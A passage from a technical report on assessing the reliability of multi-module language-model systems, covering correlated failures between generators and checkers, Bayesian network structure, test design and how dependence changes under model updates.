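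*On investigation of the Bayesian anomaly in multiple imprecise dependent information aggregation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the anomaly to misuse of dependent information. This explanation fits double counting better than it fits Guarro's example, where each calculation uses the ten runs only once and most of the gap comes from the priors.

To avoid double counting, the assessor should enter each run once, at the most detailed level in the logs. If the logs record the state of every module and the structure function is certain, the final result adds no information because it follows from the module states. It adds information when the module states don't fully determine it. For example, a generator may sometimes answer correctly without the right passage, and the final answers show how often this happens. The likelihood of a run is then the probability of the module states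 multiplied by the probability of the final result given those states.

### Coherent but inaccurate

A network can give coherent system-level probabilities if the assessor uses one joint prior and enters each run once. Those probabilities will be consistent with the chosen model and the evidence, but the model itself may be inaccurate.

In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, the two modules' failure probabilities were treated as known, at 0.001 and 0.0005. Before testing, the median estimate for the probability of a double failure was 0.00025. After 10,000 demands without a failure of either module, it rose to 0.00042. With both modules' failure probabilities fixed, a failure-free run is more likely if their failures coincide, because fewer demands then have any failure. The update follows correctly from the prior, but the result is absurd. The model predicted about 10 failures of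 one module and 5 of the other, so a sensible engineer who saw none would conclude that the supposedly known probabilities were wrong. The prior excluded that conclusion by giving every other value zero probability, and as Wilson and Fronczyk point out, no data can change a prior probability of zero.

A missing arrow can exclude the truth in the same way. Popov (2012), in *Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems...*, finds that test data can correct an assessor's false assumption that beliefs about two modules' failure probabilities are independent, but that even very strong evidence can't correct a false assumption that the modules fail independently.

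Suppose two checkers review the same 100 wrong drafts and both miss the same 10. In a network with no link between the checkers, the likelihood depends only on how many errors each one missed, so the estimated probability of a double miss is (11/102)², or 0.012, while the observed rate is 0.10. After 10,000 wrong drafts with the same pattern, the estimate would be 0.010, and its standard deviation would be about a tenth as large as before.

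## How often learned components fail together

Two checkers that share no code and exchange no messages can still miss the same errors, just because some drafts are harder to check than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for programs that separate developers write to the same specification. Their argument also applies to learned modules, because it does not depend on how the programs work inside.

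### Inputs that differ in difficulty

Imagine all the programs that developers might write for one task. Let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x, so that a high θ(x) means a difficult input. A program picked at random fails on a random demand with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Now pick two programs independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), since neither pick affects the other. Averaging over all demands gives

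P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The independence formula uses the product E[θ]². Because the variance of θ can't be negative, two separately built programs fail together, on average, at least as often as this product predicts. The actual and predicted rates match only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, a failure of the first program is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a failure of the second more likely.

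Suppose checkers of the type in the running example miss 65% of the errors in the hardest tenth of drafts and 6% in the rest. Their average miss rate is still 0.119. Two separately built checkers both miss an error with probability 0.1 × 0.65² + 0.9 × 0.06², or 0.0455, which is more than three times the 0.0142 obtained by multiplying their average miss rates. Three checkers all miss it with probability 0.028, about 16 times the product of their average miss rates.

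Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether adding programs to a majority vote always helps, and in this example it doesn't. One checker misses 11.9% of errors, a vote of three misses 8.1% and a vote of five misses 7.8%, but a vote of seven misses 8.0%. With more voters, the rate climbs towards 10%, because most checkers are wrong on the hardest tenth of errors and a larger vote is more likely to miss them. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives the general limit for language models: as the number of voters grows, the failure probability approaches the share of inputs on which a single voter is wrong more than half the time.

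The formula describes the average over all possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may share more failures than the average, or none.

Modules that do different jobs need two difficulty functions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses b(x) for the probability that a generative model introduces a flaw when handling x, and t(x) for the probability that a verifier misses that flaw. The probability of an undetected flaw is then

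E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

If b and t both rise with the same difficulty, their covariance is zero or positive. The "base model is weak" node from the running example is a simple case with two levels of difficulty. It gives the generator and the checker a covariance of 0.0087. Multiplying this covariance by 0.948, the probability that the retriever works, gives the whole increase in the probability of system failure from 0.0135 to 0.0218.

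A verifier's failures can be independent of one generator's failures and strongly correlated with another's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that human reviewers lose their independence if they read the machine's verdict before forming their own.

Experiments with real programs have found the predicted overlap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed programs often failed on the same inputs. It attributes this to developers interpreting ambiguous specifications the same way, using common design strategies and reasoning similarly. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar test of 48 programs written by AI agents that used different models, programming languages and surrounding software. Most of the programs never failed, but at least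 two failed together on 429 test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

### Modules that differ by design

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately build their modules by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between these functions can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. When it is negative, the two modules fail together less often than independent ones would.

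Suppose the second checker looks up figures in a database instead of rereading the text. It misses 3% of the errors in the hardest tenth of drafts and 12.9% of those in the rest, so its overall miss rate is also 0.119. The probability that both checkers miss an error is then 0.0089, compared with 0.0142 if their misses were independent and 0.0455 for two checkers of the first type. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide methods among the modules for certain systems that need only one working module, but they found no comparably simple rule for a two-out-of-three vote.

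A team can't assume negative covariance just because its modules look different. In their review *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded that diverse designs clearly bring some improvement over a single version, but that specialists disagreed about how much. They also considered it untenable to assume that versions fail independently.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compares programs written by language models with programs written by people. The models' programs tended to fail together, though less than the human programs did, and the test cases that were hard for models were often not hard for people. This is a reason to pair a model with a human reviewer or human-written rules. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made the models' programs more varied but did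 not make their failures differ more from those of human programs.

### Two copies of one model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports an experiment that varied how much two agents had in common. The main hypotheses and analysis were preregistered, meaning they were fixed before any results were seen. One agent worked on a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking transactions against a watchlist, and handed its output to the other. Ordinary code scored each agent against fixed rules, so the scores did not depend on a language model's judgement.

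The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b. The second ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (ministral-8b), or a model from another vendor (gemma-3-12b-it). Each of the three pairings completed 6,000 missions.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
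| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When the two agents used the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of these, or 90%. A second copy of the model would therefore have succeeded on very few of the missions that the first one failed.

The double-failure rates alone are a poor guide to how strongly the failures are linked. Ministral-8b is a weaker model, so it fails more often overall, including when the other agent fails. The odds ratio accounts for this by dividing the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed by the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded. It was about 780 for two copies of one model, 130 for different models from one vendor and 110 for models from different vendors. Changing the model significantly weakened the association. Also changing the vendor had no consistent effect,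 but the experiment used only one replacement model from each vendor, so it can't show whether vendor diversity matters in general.

Changing both the model and the vendor reduced double failures only from 36.3% to 33.1%, which is more than twice the rate expected if failures were independent. Choosing a different base model for a checker is sensible, but an assessor still shouldn't treat the checker and the module it checks as independent.

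In a handoff, the agents could also fail together because the first agent's bad output spoils the second agent's input. The researchers therefore ran smaller, secondary experiments in which the agents worked in parallel on the same mission and never saw each other's output. In one, two agents fed their results to a program that accepted the mission if either had succeeded. In the other, three agents took a two-out-of-three vote. The failures were again strongly associated, so spoiled input can't be the whole explanation.

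In the vote, two agents used the same model throughout, while the third agent's model changed. The odds ratio for those two stayed at about 160 to 210, and none of 15 statistical comparisons showed a significant change. Some other difference between the runs is therefore unlikely to have caused the effect of changing the model. The odds ratio of 780 in the handoff is considerably higher, which is consistent with propagation adding to the overlap, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

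The models were fairly small, with failure rates near 40%, and the missions came from only six task generators. If both agents failed on nearly every mission of some types and succeeded on nearly all the others, their failures would overlap almost perfectly. Other products would probably show a result in the same direction, but its size may differ.

### Hard inputs and shared blind spots

Researchers need an estimate of how hard each input is to separate hard inputs from weaknesses specific to one model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) estimated this difficulty for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each of the four players secretly followed one of two hinting conventions. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention. Three copies of a model acted as three observers judging the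 same player.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36.9% | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.3% | 15.7% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.8% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.3% | 13.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.6% | 16.2% | 0.9% |

All three copies of a Claude model were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Most of this excess came from shared difficulty. A statistical model predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate using only how hard each player was to read and how accurate each language model was. The rest of the excess was specific to the language model. Haiku 4.5 had none, while copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as difficulty alone would explain.

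About a quarter of the players had received no hint, so the models had no evidence about their convention. Most copies then answered "A", the convention listed first in the instructions. Because the copies shared this default, they were all right or all wrong together. Copies also failed together on players who had received a hint. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread such a player, three other copies all did too 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. Three copies of Opus 5.5 failed as often as 1.11 independent observers of the same accuracy would.

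More reasoning didn't make the copies more independent. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens, but its three copies were still worth only 1.10 observers. Mixing models helped somewhat. The members of teams drawn from four different Claude models all misread a hinted player together 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed teams' members were less accurate on average.

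People also tend to be wrong together. In data from a forecasting tournament, three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, but shared training made no difference. Team membership may not have been random, but the result suggests that checkers may fail together more often if they read the same retrieved passages or each other's comments.

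Failures also cluster within a single task. In the computer-use benchmark *CLASHarness* (2026), 12 of 15 models tended either to pass every check on a task or to fail at least four, with fewer results in between than independent failures would produce. After the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, this clustering remained on easy and medium tasks for several leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. However, one early mistake can cause several checks to fail, so the clustering doesn't necessarily come from a shared blind spot.

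*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for several failures in the same conversation. Two copies of a model each received half of a puzzle and had to solve it together. A language model then judged whether the pair failed at any of four stages: basing claims on the information given, asking the partner for missing facts, combining the two halves, and recalculating the answer before accepting it. In 67% of the failed runs, the pair failed at two or more stages.

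That figure alone doesn't show dependence. The failed runs averaged 2.2 failed stages out of four, and if stages failed independently at that average rate, about 76% of the runs would have two or more failures. The extremes are better evidence, because the judge found no failed stages in 13% of the failed runs and four in 22%, whereas independence would give about 4% and 9%.

One stage can also cause another to fail. For example, if the pair never combines the two halves, neither agent has much to recalculate. An arrow from one stage to the next would represent this better in a Bayesian network than a common parent would. The stages are parts of a conversation rather than separately tested modules, so their failure rates can't substitute for those of a retriever or a checker.

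### How the arrangement changes the effect

Overlapping failures help a series system and harm a redundant one, as noted earlier. For two modules with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact formulas are

series: P(system fails) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both fail)

redundant: P(system fails) = P(both fail)

If two components fail together more often but their individual failure rates stay the same, a series system, which needs both, becomes less likely to fail, and a redundant system, which needs only one, becomes more likely to fail by the same amount. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the series system fails 36% of the time and the redundant system fails 4% of the time. If the errors always coincide, both systems fail 20% of the time.

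In the cooperative card game Hanabi, errors that players share can hurt or help the team. A team with several lives can survive one player's misreading because another player may cover for it, but shared errors remove that protection. With only one life, a single misreading can also end the game, so shared errors help by making misreadings happen on fewer occasions. Beaumaster and Schrater predicted that shared errors would help in the one-life game, but the two effects cancelled out.

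In the running example, the retriever and the generator are in series, so overlap between their failures reduces the number of wrong drafts. If every retriever failure fell on a question that the generator would get wrong anyway, 6.5% of drafts would be wrong instead of 11.3%. If the checker still missed 11.9% of errors, the system's failure rate would fall from 1.35% to 0.77%.

Overlap between the generator and the checker has the opposite effect. Suppose the checker misses 60% of the generator's own errors, perhaps because the same false belief makes a wrong answer look right to both, and 11.9% of the remaining errors, which come from the retriever alone. The system's failure probability is then

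0.065 × 0.60 + 0.048 × 0.119 = 0.045

The user now receives a wrong answer about once in 22 questions instead of once in 74. The module tests don't rule this out, because they used only planted errors.

### Effective recall

Anchan and Sen express the effect of a shared cause as a reduction in the verifier's recall, the share of failures that it catches. If q is the recall when the causes differ, and ρ is the probability that the generator and the verifier share the cause of a failure, then

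effective recall = q(1 − ρ)

The formula assumes that the verifier never catches a failure whose cause it shares. Here ρ is a probability, not a correlation coefficient. In the case above, the checker catches only 40% of the generator's errors, which corresponds to ρ = 0.55 with the running example's q of 0.881.

| Share of the generator's errors with a shared cause (ρ) | Effective recall on those errors overall | System failure probability |
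|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.0135 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.028 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.070 |

A shared cause behind a quarter of the generator's errors is enough to double the system's failure probability. It also reduces the benefit of improving the checker. If the team raises the checker's recall on planted errors from 0.881 to 0.95, the independence formula predicts that the system's failure probability will fall by more than half, from 0.0135 to 0.0057. With ρ = 0.55, it falls only from 0.045 to 0.039.

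Adding checkers of the same type has a similar limit. In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a formula in which the combined miss rate of correlated checkers can't fall below one checker's miss rate multiplied by their correlation. For checkers with a miss rate of 0.119 and a correlation of 0.3, this floor is 0.036. On a set of programming problems, going from one checker to three raised their system's accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.8% and used about 2.6 times as many tokens. The small gain is consistent with such a floor, but extra checkers may also have helped little on problems where every proposed program was badly wrong.

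Giving the verifier a fresh context, without the generator's earlier reasoning, might reduce ρ. Anchan and Sen consider this plausible but did not test it. They suggest a test that runs the same verifier prompt on the same drafts, once in the generator's conversation and once in a fresh one. A fresh context adds no new evidence, so a verifier with the same false information could still make the same mistake. A database lookup or a program that recalculates the answer would give the verifier information that the generator didn't have.

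### When a better module makes the system worse

Improving one module usually helps those that depend on it. In a secondary experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the first agent ran on grok-4.5, which failed on only 1.7% of missions. The second agent still ran on mistral-small-24b, but it received cleaner input, so its failure rate was 5.9%, compared with about 37% when the first agent was much weaker.

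Improving one machine-learning model can make the models that use its output perform worse, even after those models are retrained. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Fixes That Fail*, using a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images, and attributed it to entanglement between the models.

Two models are entangled when the performance of one depends on the particular outputs and errors of the other. A downstream model may have learned to correct the upstream model's usual errors, and those corrections can do harm when the errors change. Retraining the downstream model fixes that mismatch, but it can't recover information missing from the new outputs. For example, a depth estimator could become more accurate on average while losing detail at the edges of small objects. A pedestrian detector that needs those edges would then have less information to learn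 from.

A new generator can also make an unchanged checker miss more errors. Suppose the new generator fails on 4.5% of questions instead of 6.5%, but its errors are subtler. If the checker misses more than about 17% of these errors, the system fails more often than before. If it misses 40% of them, the system's failure probability rises from 0.0135 to 0.024, even though the generator fails almost a third less often when tested alone.

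Redundant copies can show a similar effect. In the Hanabi experiment, Opus 5.5 was slightly more accurate than Sonnet 5.5, but its three copies were all wrong 16.2% of the time, compared with 13.9% for Sonnet's. Beaumaster and Schrater give no confidence interval for that difference, so it may be due to chance.

Debugging can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off between making each version more reliable and keeping the versions different. If a team corrects two checkers using the same test errors, both will get better at catching those errors, and the errors that remain are more likely to be ones both miss. Their joint miss rate will then fall by less than their separate scores suggest.

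## Why test data rarely reveal the true dependence structure

An assessor who expects learned modules to fail together still has to find out how strongly their failures are correlated in a particular product. Testing each module separately can't show this.

### Separate tests

Testing two modules on separate inputs shows how often each fails, but not how often they fail on the same demand. Suppose the checker's miss rate of 0.119 in the running example is only an overall rate, which may not hold for the questions where the draft is actually wrong. Since 11.3% of drafts are wrong, the system's failure probability could then be anything from 0 to 0.113. It is 0 if the checker catches every real error and misses only errors planted in drafts that would otherwise have been right, and 0.113 if it misses every real error. In the second case, the checker must miss only 0.6% of the errors planted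 on the other questions for its overall miss rate to stay at 0.119.

Both extremes are implausible, but the test counts don't rule out either. The estimate of 0.0135 is correct only if the checker's misses are independent of the product's errors. More separate tests would locate the ends of the range more precisely but would not narrow it.

### Tests on the same demand

A co-executed test scores several modules on the same demand, so it can record co-failures directly, but co-failures are rare. Two independent modules that each fail 5% of the time fail together on about one demand in 400. If a shared cause doubled that rate, 400 runs would produce two co-failures on average instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A team would need about 3,600 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level. If each module failed only 1% of the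 time, the team would need 25 times as many runs.

Strong dependence takes far fewer runs to detect. If the two modules shared half their failures, 400 runs would give about ten co-failures. The more reliable the modules are, the less a test of a given size reveals about their dependence. The experiment described earlier, with 2,177 double failures in 6,000 missions, gave a clear result partly because each agent failed on nearly 40% of missions.

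In the running example, the team could run the checker's 40 tests on questions that the generator also answers. The expected number of questions on which both fail is 0.3 if their failures are independent and 0.7 if they share the weak base model described earlier. In either case, the most likely result is that they never fail together. A more efficient test is to collect wrong drafts that the product has written and count how many the checker passes. The network without a shared cause predicts that the checker will pass 11.9% of them, and the network with the weak base model predicts 19.2%. Even if the team knew the miss rate on planted errors exactly, it would need about 140 wrong drafts to tell these predictions apart, which means running and grading roughly 1,200 questions.

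For two fully redundant modules, measuring the co-failure probability takes as many runs as testing the whole system. Test results with no co-failures can also be misleading. Suppose the modules each fail once in 1,000 demands and fail together once in 100,000. Then 50,000 runs have a 61% chance of containing no co-failure. A team might take that as evidence that the modules fail independently and estimate the joint failure probability at one in a million, which is ten times too low.

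### Different graphs that fit the same data

Even unlimited test results may not show which way the arrows point, because different graphs can imply the same conditional independences among their variables. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. According to *Towards Characterizing Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs with Latent Variables* (2012), two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of nodes and have the same unshielded colliders, which are nodes with arrows from two parents that are not linked to each other.

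The chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C are equivalent. In both, A and C are related only through B, so they become independent once the assessor knows B. The graph A → B ← C isn't equivalent to them, because there A and C are independent until the assessor knows B. The retriever, the draft and the generator form this pattern, which produces the explaining away described earlier.

A pipeline removes much of the ambiguity because its modules run in a known order. For example, there can be no arrow from the checker's verdict back to the first draft. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) prove in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* that ordinary observation is enough to distinguish any two graphs when the order is fixed and there are no unmeasured causes.

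Unmeasured shared causes make the dependence structure ambiguous again. Suppose two modules run one after the other, each fails on 10% of questions, and both fail on 5%. One possible explanation is a direct arrow from the first module to the second, so that a failure of the first raises the second's failure probability from 5.6% to 50%. Another is that a fifth of the questions are hard in some way that nobody has recorded. On those questions, each module fails half the time, independently of the other, and neither fails on the rest. Both explanations give the same probability for every combination of failures, so no number of ordinary runs can distinguish them.

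For the same reason, the choice doesn't affect the estimate of how often the present system fails, but it does affect predictions about what happens when the team changes something. If the team repairs the first module completely, the second module's failure rate falls to 5.6% in the network with the direct arrow but stays at 10% in the network with the shared cause.

The team can settle the question with an intervention. They give the second module a correct input every time, whatever the first module produced, and measure whether it fails on 5.6% or 10% of questions. The generator's tests in the running example already work this way, since the testers always supplied the right passage. Ansanelli and colleagues show that forcing each variable into just one of its states is enough to learn the structure, provided the experimenters do this for every subset of the variables. Their example is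 a study in which researchers can ask people to stop smoking but not to start. A team can likewise learn the structure by making modules work, without making them fail.

In principle, such interventions can distinguish 72 structures for three modules in a fixed order and 7,232 for four. These figures assume that the probabilities are known exactly, but a few hundred tests give only estimates. Even with exact probabilities, if one unmeasured cause affects all three modules, no experiment on the modules can show whether another affects just two of them.

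### Three modules with identical pairwise results

Testing every pair of modules together doesn't determine how three will behave. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* constructs two systems in which each module succeeds with probability 0.6 and each pair succeeds together with probability 0.465. The systems differ only in how the successes combine:

| Modules that succeed | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
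| All three | 0.392 | 0.330 |
| Exactly two | 0.219 | 0.404 |
| Exactly one | 0.185 | 0 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.265 |

In series, system A works 39.2% of the time and system B 33.0%. System B is also worse if one working module is enough, because its three modules all fail together more often. But under a majority vote, system B fails less often, 26.5% of the time compared with 38.9% for system A. An assessor with only pairwise results can't tell which system the team has built, and can't say which one is the more cautious assumption without knowing how the modules are arranged.

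System A follows a Gaussian one-factor model, in which a single hidden condition affects all the modules. This model is a common choice in reliability work. An assessor who fits it to the pairwise results gets 0.392 for both systems, which is 0.062 too high for system B.

More data of the same kind make this mistake worse. Assessors often report a lower confidence bound, which they get by refitting the model to random resamples of the data. The distance from the bound to the fitted value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tests, but the 0.062 gap between the fitted and true values doesn't shrink. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that the probability of the bound being at or below the true value therefore falls to zero as n grows.

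In simulations of system B, a bound designed to be valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of repetitions with 250 tests, 7% with 500, 3% with 1,000 and 1% with 2,000. In the same simulations of system A, where the fitted model was correct, the bound was valid in 94% to 96% of repetitions. An analyst cannot tell from the bound alone whether the fitted model is correct. A posterior from a network with a missing arrow likewise narrows around the wrong value as tests are added.

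The simulated tests scored all three modules on the same demands, so counting how often all three succeeded would have revealed the error. In 2,000 runs of system B, all three would succeed on about 33%, with a standard error of one percentage point, while the model gives 39%. A team is most likely to miss this error if it has tested its modules only one at a time or in pairs, or if it reduces fuller logs to pairwise summaries before fitting a model.

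### A warning sign in the running example

End-to-end tests can expose a wrong structure if the error is large. Suppose the team in the running example runs the complete product on 50 questions, and four wrong answers reach the user. If the network's estimated failure probability of 0.0135 were correct, four or more failures would occur in about 0.5% of such tests. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimate raises this to about 1%, still low enough to doubt the network. Statisticians call this comparison a predictive check.

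An assessor who skips the check and just updates the network may not notice the problem. With the retriever and the generator held at their means, the checker's estimated miss rate rises from 0.119 to about 0.18, and the system estimate rises to about 2%. If all three modules' failure probabilities can change, the system estimate reaches about 2.4%. Both estimates are below the observed rate of 8% and the lower end of its 95% interval, which is about 3%. The update changes the checker's estimate most because the checker has had the fewest tests, although the fault may be a missing arrow and not a poor checker.

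For the network to produce an 8% failure rate, either the checker would have to miss 71% of wrong drafts or two-thirds of all drafts would have to be wrong. The team can find out which is true by grading the 50 drafts, since about six should be wrong in the first case and about 34 in the second.

*Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) describes a general form of this check, called node-splitting. The assessor makes two copies of an uncertain quantity, estimates each from a different part of the evidence, and compares the estimates. For the checker's miss rate, the planted-error tests give a mean of 0.119 and a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.23. The 50 complete runs, with a uniform prior and the other modules at their means, give a mean of 0.66 and an interval from 0.26 to 0.98. The intervals don't overlap, so a single miss rate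 poorly explains both sets of tests.

Each split requires another run of the model, and an assessor who splits every node will get some false alarms by chance. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) adds that the interpretation depends on how the assessor measures conflict, and that node-splitting doesn't use statistics that could better describe the kind of conflict. In the running example, a shared base model would cause the same conflict as planted errors that are too easy to spot.

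Predictive checks also tend to miss moderate errors. If the true failure probability were 0.0218, as with the weak base model, the team would need about 1,600 complete runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 0.0135.

### Leaving the structure open

Work on "almost-series" systems treats the structure in the design as an assumption that data can contradict. Such a system is designed as a series, but its components may interact, or the finished product may not match the design. An assessor with data from both the components and the complete system can test the series formula. The test checks the series structure and the independence of the components together, so a rejection doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

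Wilson and colleagues added a bias term β to their two-component system, which estimates how far the system departs from the formula. The same correction can also be applied to the predicted odds in the running example, although that system isn't a pure series. The network gives odds of 73 to 1 that the product works, while four failures in 50 runs give 11.5 to 1. Suppose the assessor gives β a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps the modules at their means. The most probable value of β is then −1.4, which corresponds to a system failure probability of about 5%. This is much closer to the observed 8% than the fixed network's 2%. However, β doesn't identify the cause of the discrepancy, and a narrower prior would pull the estimated failure probability back towards the predicted 0.0135.

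An assessor with particular suspicions can compare several networks instead. Each network starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule multiplies by the probability of the observed result under that network. The following table does this for three versions of the running example, with equal prior weights and fixed failure probabilities:

| Network | System failure probability | Probability of 4 failures in 50 | Weight afterwards |
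|---|---|---|---|
| No link between generator and checker | 0.0135 | 0.004 | 3% |
| Shared weak base model | 0.0218 | 0.019 | 14% |
| Checker misses 60% of the generator's errors | 0.045 | 0.114 | 83% |

The weighted average of the three failure probabilities is 0.041. The module tests alone would have left the weights at one third each, because all three networks fit the test results equally well. Even complete observations may not distinguish Markov-equivalent graphs. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) notes that in such models the likelihood can't distinguish equivalent graphs, so their relative weights depend on the priors.

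The average also includes only the networks on the list. If the real cause is an interface fault that none of the three includes, the network with the highest failure probability will still get most of the weight because it fits the data best of the three.

### Swapping modules and injecting faults

A team can learn more about why components fail together by changing the system on purpose than by repeating ordinary runs. To test whether a shared base model is the cause, it can give the same wrong drafts to a second checker that runs on a different model. If both checkers miss planted errors equally often but the new one catches more of the generator's own errors, the generator and the original checker probably share a weakness. If both checkers miss the same errors, those errors may be hard for any model, or the same retrieved passage may be misleading both checkers.

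The model-swapping experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* shows how easily other differences can confound such a comparison. One replacement model was weaker than the original, so the swap changed ability as well as identity. Using two models with equal failure rates would separate these effects. The pairings also ran one after another within about four hours, so a change by the provider during that time could have affected only some of them. Alternating between pairings would reduce this risk.

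The team should also compare odds ratios, because the raw overlap in failures can mislead. Of the missions that at least one agent failed, both failed 74% when they used different models from the same vendor and 79% when their models came from different vendors, but the odds ratios did not differ significantly.

Fault injection changes what passes between modules. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recommends it for communication faults that are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live product. One tool, AgentChaos, alters the responses a language model returns. In the running example, the team could replace the right passage with an outdated one and record whether the checker notices. This tests whether a bad passage directly affects the checker. Like other stress tests, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in use, and it can't show whether some other condition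 makes the retriever and the checker fail together.

The results are harder to interpret if the checker is an agent that can look things up. An agent that accepts the outdated passage has ignored contrary evidence only if valid evidence was visible before it first relied on the passage, and whether and when that happens depends on the agent's choices. *SSCBench* (2026) calls this condition evidential validity. Such distinctions materially affected the evaluation in 1,191 runs with injected faults across five agent configurations. A team that counts every accepted fault as ignored evidence could therefore draw the wrong arrow in its Bayesian network.

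*SETA* (2026) changes a system's input and traces the original and altered runs through each module. It then uses the runs where the whole system fails to estimate how much each module contributes to the inconsistencies. This can locate an unstable module, but a module that gives the same wrong answer every time will look consistent. The method also scales the modules' contributions relative to each other, so it doesn't separately estimate the contribution of a cause that several modules share.

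### Dependence that changes over time

Even a team that has measured the dependence can't rely on the result for long. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families, and one from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six benchmarks. It found that an update can raise average accuracy and still cause failures on questions the older version answered correctly. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted these failures across all tasks.

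A new generator could therefore fail as often as the old one, but with more of its failures on questions where the checker is weak. Retesting the generator alone wouldn't reveal this.

The prompt affects how much a model update disrupts a component. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge the relevance of search results. In nearly all model families, a prompt with a rigid, multi-step rubric led to much higher rates of lost capability after a version change than another prompt did. The researchers suggest that a small shift in one step can change the whole assessment. A checker that uses a long rubric may have the same problem.

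The team may not know that a hosted model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update a model without changing the endpoint that customers' software calls, and that they rarely disclose which abilities got worse. If the generator and the checker use the same hosted model, one such update changes both.

There is also some evidence that better models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are substantially more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 models into five performance bands and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Mistakes were more similar in the more capable bands. *Correlated Errors* mainly measures how often two models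 choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, rather than how often both are wrong, so an assessor can't take a co-failure probability from it. Given both findings, though, an assessor shouldn't assume that upgrading two modules will make them less dependent.

A change in users can alter the dependence without any change to the software. The two checkers from earlier do badly on the hardest tenth of drafts, and their joint miss rate is 0.0455, or 3.2 times the product of their separate rates. If hard drafts become twice as common, each checker's miss rate rises by half, to 0.178, while the joint miss rate nearly doubles, to 0.087. The joint rate is then 2.8 times the product, so the team can't reuse the old ratio as a correction factor either.

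*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* limits each of its reliability guarantees to one mix of missions, one set of model versions and one arrangement of agents. In a Bayesian estimate, the assessor can keep the old retriever tests after the generator is replaced, but not the old counts of how often the generator and checker failed together, because those counts came from the previous generator.

To see how much has changed, the team can run every new version on a fixed set of questions and record which ones fail, not just how many. Suppose the old generator failed on 26 of 400 questions and the new one fails on 24, but only 10 questions are failed by both. The failure rate has barely changed, yet 14 of the 24 failures are new, and nobody has tested the checker on those errors. Some of the difference may be random variation between runs, so the team should also run the old version twice and compare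 which questions fail each time.

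## Giving a defensible range when dependence is uncertain

An assessor who can't establish how modules fail together can still calculate how much this dependence matters and report a range. For example, if two redundant modules each fail on 5% of demands, they fail together on 0.25% of demands if their failures are independent and on 5% if their failures always coincide. The range narrows as the evidence improves from separate module tests to joint tests and then to complete runs.

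### Bounds from separate module tests

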